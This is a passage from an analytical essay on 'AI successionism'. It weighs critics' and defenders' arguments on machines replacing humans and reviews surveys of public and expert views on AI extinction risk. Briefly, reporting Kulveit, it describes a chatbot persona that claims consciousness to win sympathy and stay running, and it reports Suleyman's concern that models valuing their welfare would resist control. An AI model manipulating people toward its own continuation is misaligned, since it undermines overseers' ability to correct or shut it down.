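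Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, complains that the new label makes such people's views seem less objectionable than they are. Successionists want machines to displace humans, while others want humans to become posthuman. Torres thinks biological humanity would die out either way. A third group says that humans and posthumans could coexist, but Torres finds this implausible because ordinary humans would be useless to the posthumans and would use up their resources.

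That is a prediction about what posthumans would care about. Humans still set land aside for gorillas, though few gorillas are left. Torres's distinction matters morally even if the prediction is right. A woman who chooses to have her brain replaced part by part has agreed to whatever she loses, but her neighbour has a complaint if he wanted to stay as he was and is crowded out by her descendants.

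In *Sarah Bakewell on Posthumanism, Transhumanism*, the writer Sarah Bakewell contrasts the posthumanists who would remove human consciousness from the world with the transhumanists who would spread it through the universe. She thinks both make the mistake of treating humanity as it is now as "something transitional or wrong". But a man who takes up running to be healthier does not despise himself, and a transhumanist could say much the same about wanting a better memory or a longer life.

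### What humanists reply

Samuel wants humanists to offer something better than disgust. She argues in Vox that value is always value *to* someone, and that "we're valuable to us". Williams and Korsgaard argued the same, and the argument undermines Faggella's talk of cosmic questions, which assumes that one kind of being can be more valuable from no point of view at all. It would not refute a successionist who said only that the machines' lives would be valuable to the machines. Samuel recalls an old Jewish teaching that everyone should carry two slips of paper, one saying "I am but dust and ashes" and the other saying that the world was created for them. In her years of reporting on AI, she has seen more and more people forget the second.

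Samuel also thinks successionists have found a real gap in humanism. Humans have always changed. Farming altered even the shape of their jaws, and in a million years they will be different again. So humanists cannot simply insist that people stay as they are, and Samuel wants them to work out which changes to welcome. That is fair, but people can object to replacement without a finished answer. French speakers, for example, would object to abolishing French even though it has changed greatly over the past thousand years.

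Her example of a humanism that stands still is *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's May 2026 encyclical, which calls it a pressing duty "to remain profoundly human". As she reads it, technology may cure diseases but shouldn't augment the species. The pope's case rests partly on the belief that God gave humans their dignity, which most successionists do not share. In October he made an argument to AI scientists that does not depend on that belief. According to Catholic World News, he warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, and insisted that people must oversee decisions about life, freedom and the use of force. A company could try to blame its software for a death, but giving one party rights need not excuse another. Parents, for example, still have to pay for a window their child breaks, even though the child has rights.

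Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, denies that AI systems are conscious or suffer. If he is right, no existing AI system could pass Faggella's test. TechSpot reported in December 2026 that he had also called efforts to protect the welfare of AI models "very dangerous", because models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. This second argument is about controlling models and doesn't bear on whether they have any welfare.

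Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, is a humanist who likes technology. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), she objects to the word "superhuman" because it leaves out what is most important about being human. If the word only means "better at tasks", a machine could be superhuman without loving anybody. In an interview in *What’s driving transhumanism to become more popular these days?* (2026), she describes contempt for humanity as a symptom. She says people find it hard to have faith in one another because they are tired, lonely and afraid of the future and local networks of care have broken down, and that some of them mistake this low point for enlightenment.

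Vallor may be right about the mood, but her remark, like Turing's about consolation, only explains why people hold a view. People who hold it out of loneliness can still have good arguments for it.

### Kulveit's explanation, and its mirror image

Jan Kulveit, first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, gives a more detailed account of the successionists' motives in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. He thinks it is painful to build AI while knowing the arguments that it could be catastrophic, because nearly everyone wants to be the hero of their own story and AI developers are hastening something that might kill their children. They may also grieve at the thought of becoming obsolete, dread extinction and fear being on the wrong side of history, and they may have grown up believing that progress makes life better. Ideas that remove this discomfort will spread, he argues. A successful one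 would let AI developers believe that they are heroes, that history is on their side and that the future will be good.

Successionism does all this, and Kulveit shows how it can use older ideas to do so. Contempt for humans makes the loss seem smaller. Faggella has tweeted that "dumb apes forever" would be a bad ending for life on Earth. The campaign against racism and speciesism provides a way to call people who defend humanity bigots. Talk of mind-children presents a defeat as an inheritance, and talk of inevitability relieves everyone of the decision. Machines could contribute too. Kulveit suggests that a chatbot persona that claims to be conscious and wins people's sympathy is more likely to be kept running, though companies also train their models to seem harmless and content.

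He could have added other motives, such as status and pride. Qureshi summarises the writer Jasmine Sun's observation that "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, so an engineer who worries publicly about humanity's future may lose status. Sutton recommends pride.

This explanation can be tested, because Kulveit expects the discomfort to be greatest among people who work close to the most advanced AI, and to grow as that AI gets nearer. In a survey of AI researchers that Tech Brew (2025) describes, those who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were more likely to want fast development and to see more benefits than risks, which loosely fits the explanation. But their optimism may have come first, and people who like the idea of succession may choose to work at AI companies. To separate these possibilities, someone would have to survey the same researchers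 before they joined a laboratory and again a few years later.

The history counts somewhat against Kulveit. Moravec welcomed successors in 1988, when the best robots were spray-painting cars and he had little to feel guilty about. Something else must have attracted him, whether the arguments, the grandeur of the story or the hope of outliving his body.

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit says openly that he considers successionism false and dangerous, and tries to explain why it spreads. A reader objected in the comments that one could tell the same sort of story about belief in catastrophic risk from AI. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that this belief appeals to people because it makes them feel they possess a secret of the highest importance. Another reader complained that nearly everyone who studies how ideas spread is hoping for a scientific reason why their opponents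 are wrong. Kulveit agreed that belief in AI risk is a strange and interesting case too. He defended his choice of successionism by saying that almost no philosophers endorse the forms he discusses, and that those who look at the arguments find clear mistakes. But the philosopher Shiller argued for a similar view with more care than the tweets Kulveit quotes, so a critic of successionism should answer him too.

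Humanists have motives too. They may fear losing their jobs or standing, and they are loyal to their group and like to think well of it. The pope leads an institution that has taught for centuries that God made humans in his image. Suleyman's employer sells AI systems as tools, which would be harder to justify if the systems had rights. Musk is competing with companies whose leaders he accuses of not caring about humanity. If motives like these were enough to discredit a belief, they would discredit most people's beliefs on both sides.

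The debunking argument is, however, stronger against some beliefs than others. A successionist who says that machines would be more valuable from the point of view of the universe, or a humanist who says that humans are the summit of creation, is making a claim whose truth does not depend on how anyone feels. If vanity or guilt explains either belief, and nothing else supports it, the believer should give it up. Samuel's claim that we are valuable to us requires only that people care about one another, so it holds whatever causes them to care. It would be just as true of machines that were attached to one another.

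### What is left of the case

Successionists make some good points, apart from the flattery. Nothing guarantees humans their leading role. Machines with minds could have lives worth living, and if they did, those lives would matter. A future in which humans stay exactly as they are for a million years is neither likely nor especially attractive. But these points are much better arguments for including machines in the future than for replacing people.

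Kulveit describes a common mistake. Someone argues that some form of succession might one day be desirable, which is hard to deny, and then behaves as if this showed that any succession that happens by default is good. Faggella and Shiller describe ideal successors, but Sutton's four steps are about competition among people who agree on nothing, and there is no reason to expect competition to select for bliss or kindness. Anyone who wants a worthy successor therefore has a reason to oppose most of the ways a successor could come about.

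Some of the other replies in the appendix to *The Memetics of AI Successionism* are weaker. Kulveit says that extinction would betray the countless generations who struggled to bring us here. Those generations wanted many things, including some that we have rightly abandoned, and they did not foresee that anyone would build a machine with a mind. He argues more convincingly that people do not yet understand consciousness or value well enough to make an irreversible choice, and that humans could become much wiser before they have to make it.

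His best reply concerns legitimacy. Most people want their children to inherit the future, so in practice successionists could succeed only by force or trickery. Shiller hoped to avoid both by letting humanity dwindle through free choice, but that would require nearly everybody to make the same choice in every generation. If 99% of people agreed to have no children, the remaining 1% would number 80 million. If their descendants increased by 1% a year, there would be eight billion people again in about 460 years, so humanity would die out only if somebody stopped them.

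People who refuse to be replaced do not have to prove that they are worth more than the machines. If a brilliant violinist attacks a bad one in the street, the bad one may fight back, and a court will not consider which of them plays better. A family can also object to losing their house without claiming to be the best family who could live in it, which answers Sutton's warning about the feeling of entitlement in "we are here first". This justification is more modest than the resistance Williams imagined, because it needs no loyalty to the species and any being could claim the same right. For that reason it also has limits. It covers people whom someone is trying to remove, but it would not entitle them to mistreat peaceful machines that had minds, or to keep every other kind of mind from existing.

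### What surveys have asked

If consent matters this much, it would help to know how many people would give it. Torres writes in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that nearly all of the roughly 8.3 billion people on Earth do not want AI or any other digital posthumans to take over. Samuel thinks the average person would find the successionist view repugnant. Both are probably right about most people, but they are relying on common sense, because pollsters have mainly asked how likely people think a catastrophe is and how worried they are about it.

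The largest survey of experts, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 respondents. One version of its question asked how likely it was that advances in AI would lead to extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The 1,321 respondents who answered this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A minority gave very high estimates, which raised the mean. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard put a similar question to their audience, the mean before the event was 50.5%, but people who attend an event about AI and extinction are unlikely to be representative of the public.

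The question groups the death of everyone with a permanent loss of power, although Teslo's engineer regarded the second as a fortunate escape from the first. It also leaves open whether the outcome would be bad, so a cheerful apocalyptic who looks forward to it could answer 90%.

Surveys of Americans have found a good deal of fear:

| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI, Morality, and Sentience survey, 2023 | US public | 47.9% agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction" |
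| Politico and Public First, September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | US public | 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival |

In the first of these surveys, described in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), 57.2% agreed that humanity would be able to control powerful AI systems. If the same people answered both questions, at least 5% must have agreed both that AI would probably cause human extinction and that humans would be able to control it. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, so the 47.9% figure may be too high.

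Most of these people do not seem to welcome the prospect. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about concern, and people are not usually concerned about things they hope for. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 48% of respondents in the Politico survey wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted it to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans would rather slow AI down than stop it. But people might favour a pause because they fear for their jobs, or oppose one because they do not believe that machines could ever take over.

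A survey about replacement itself would need separate questions about possibilities that successionists and their critics tend to conflate. The questions could cover whether people would accept conscious machines that lived alongside humans, machines that governed humans well, and machines that lived on after humans had freely stopped having children, and whether they would accept any of these if other people refused. AI researchers' answers would be especially interesting because a few thousand of them have far more influence over what happens than the other eight billion people who would have to live with it.
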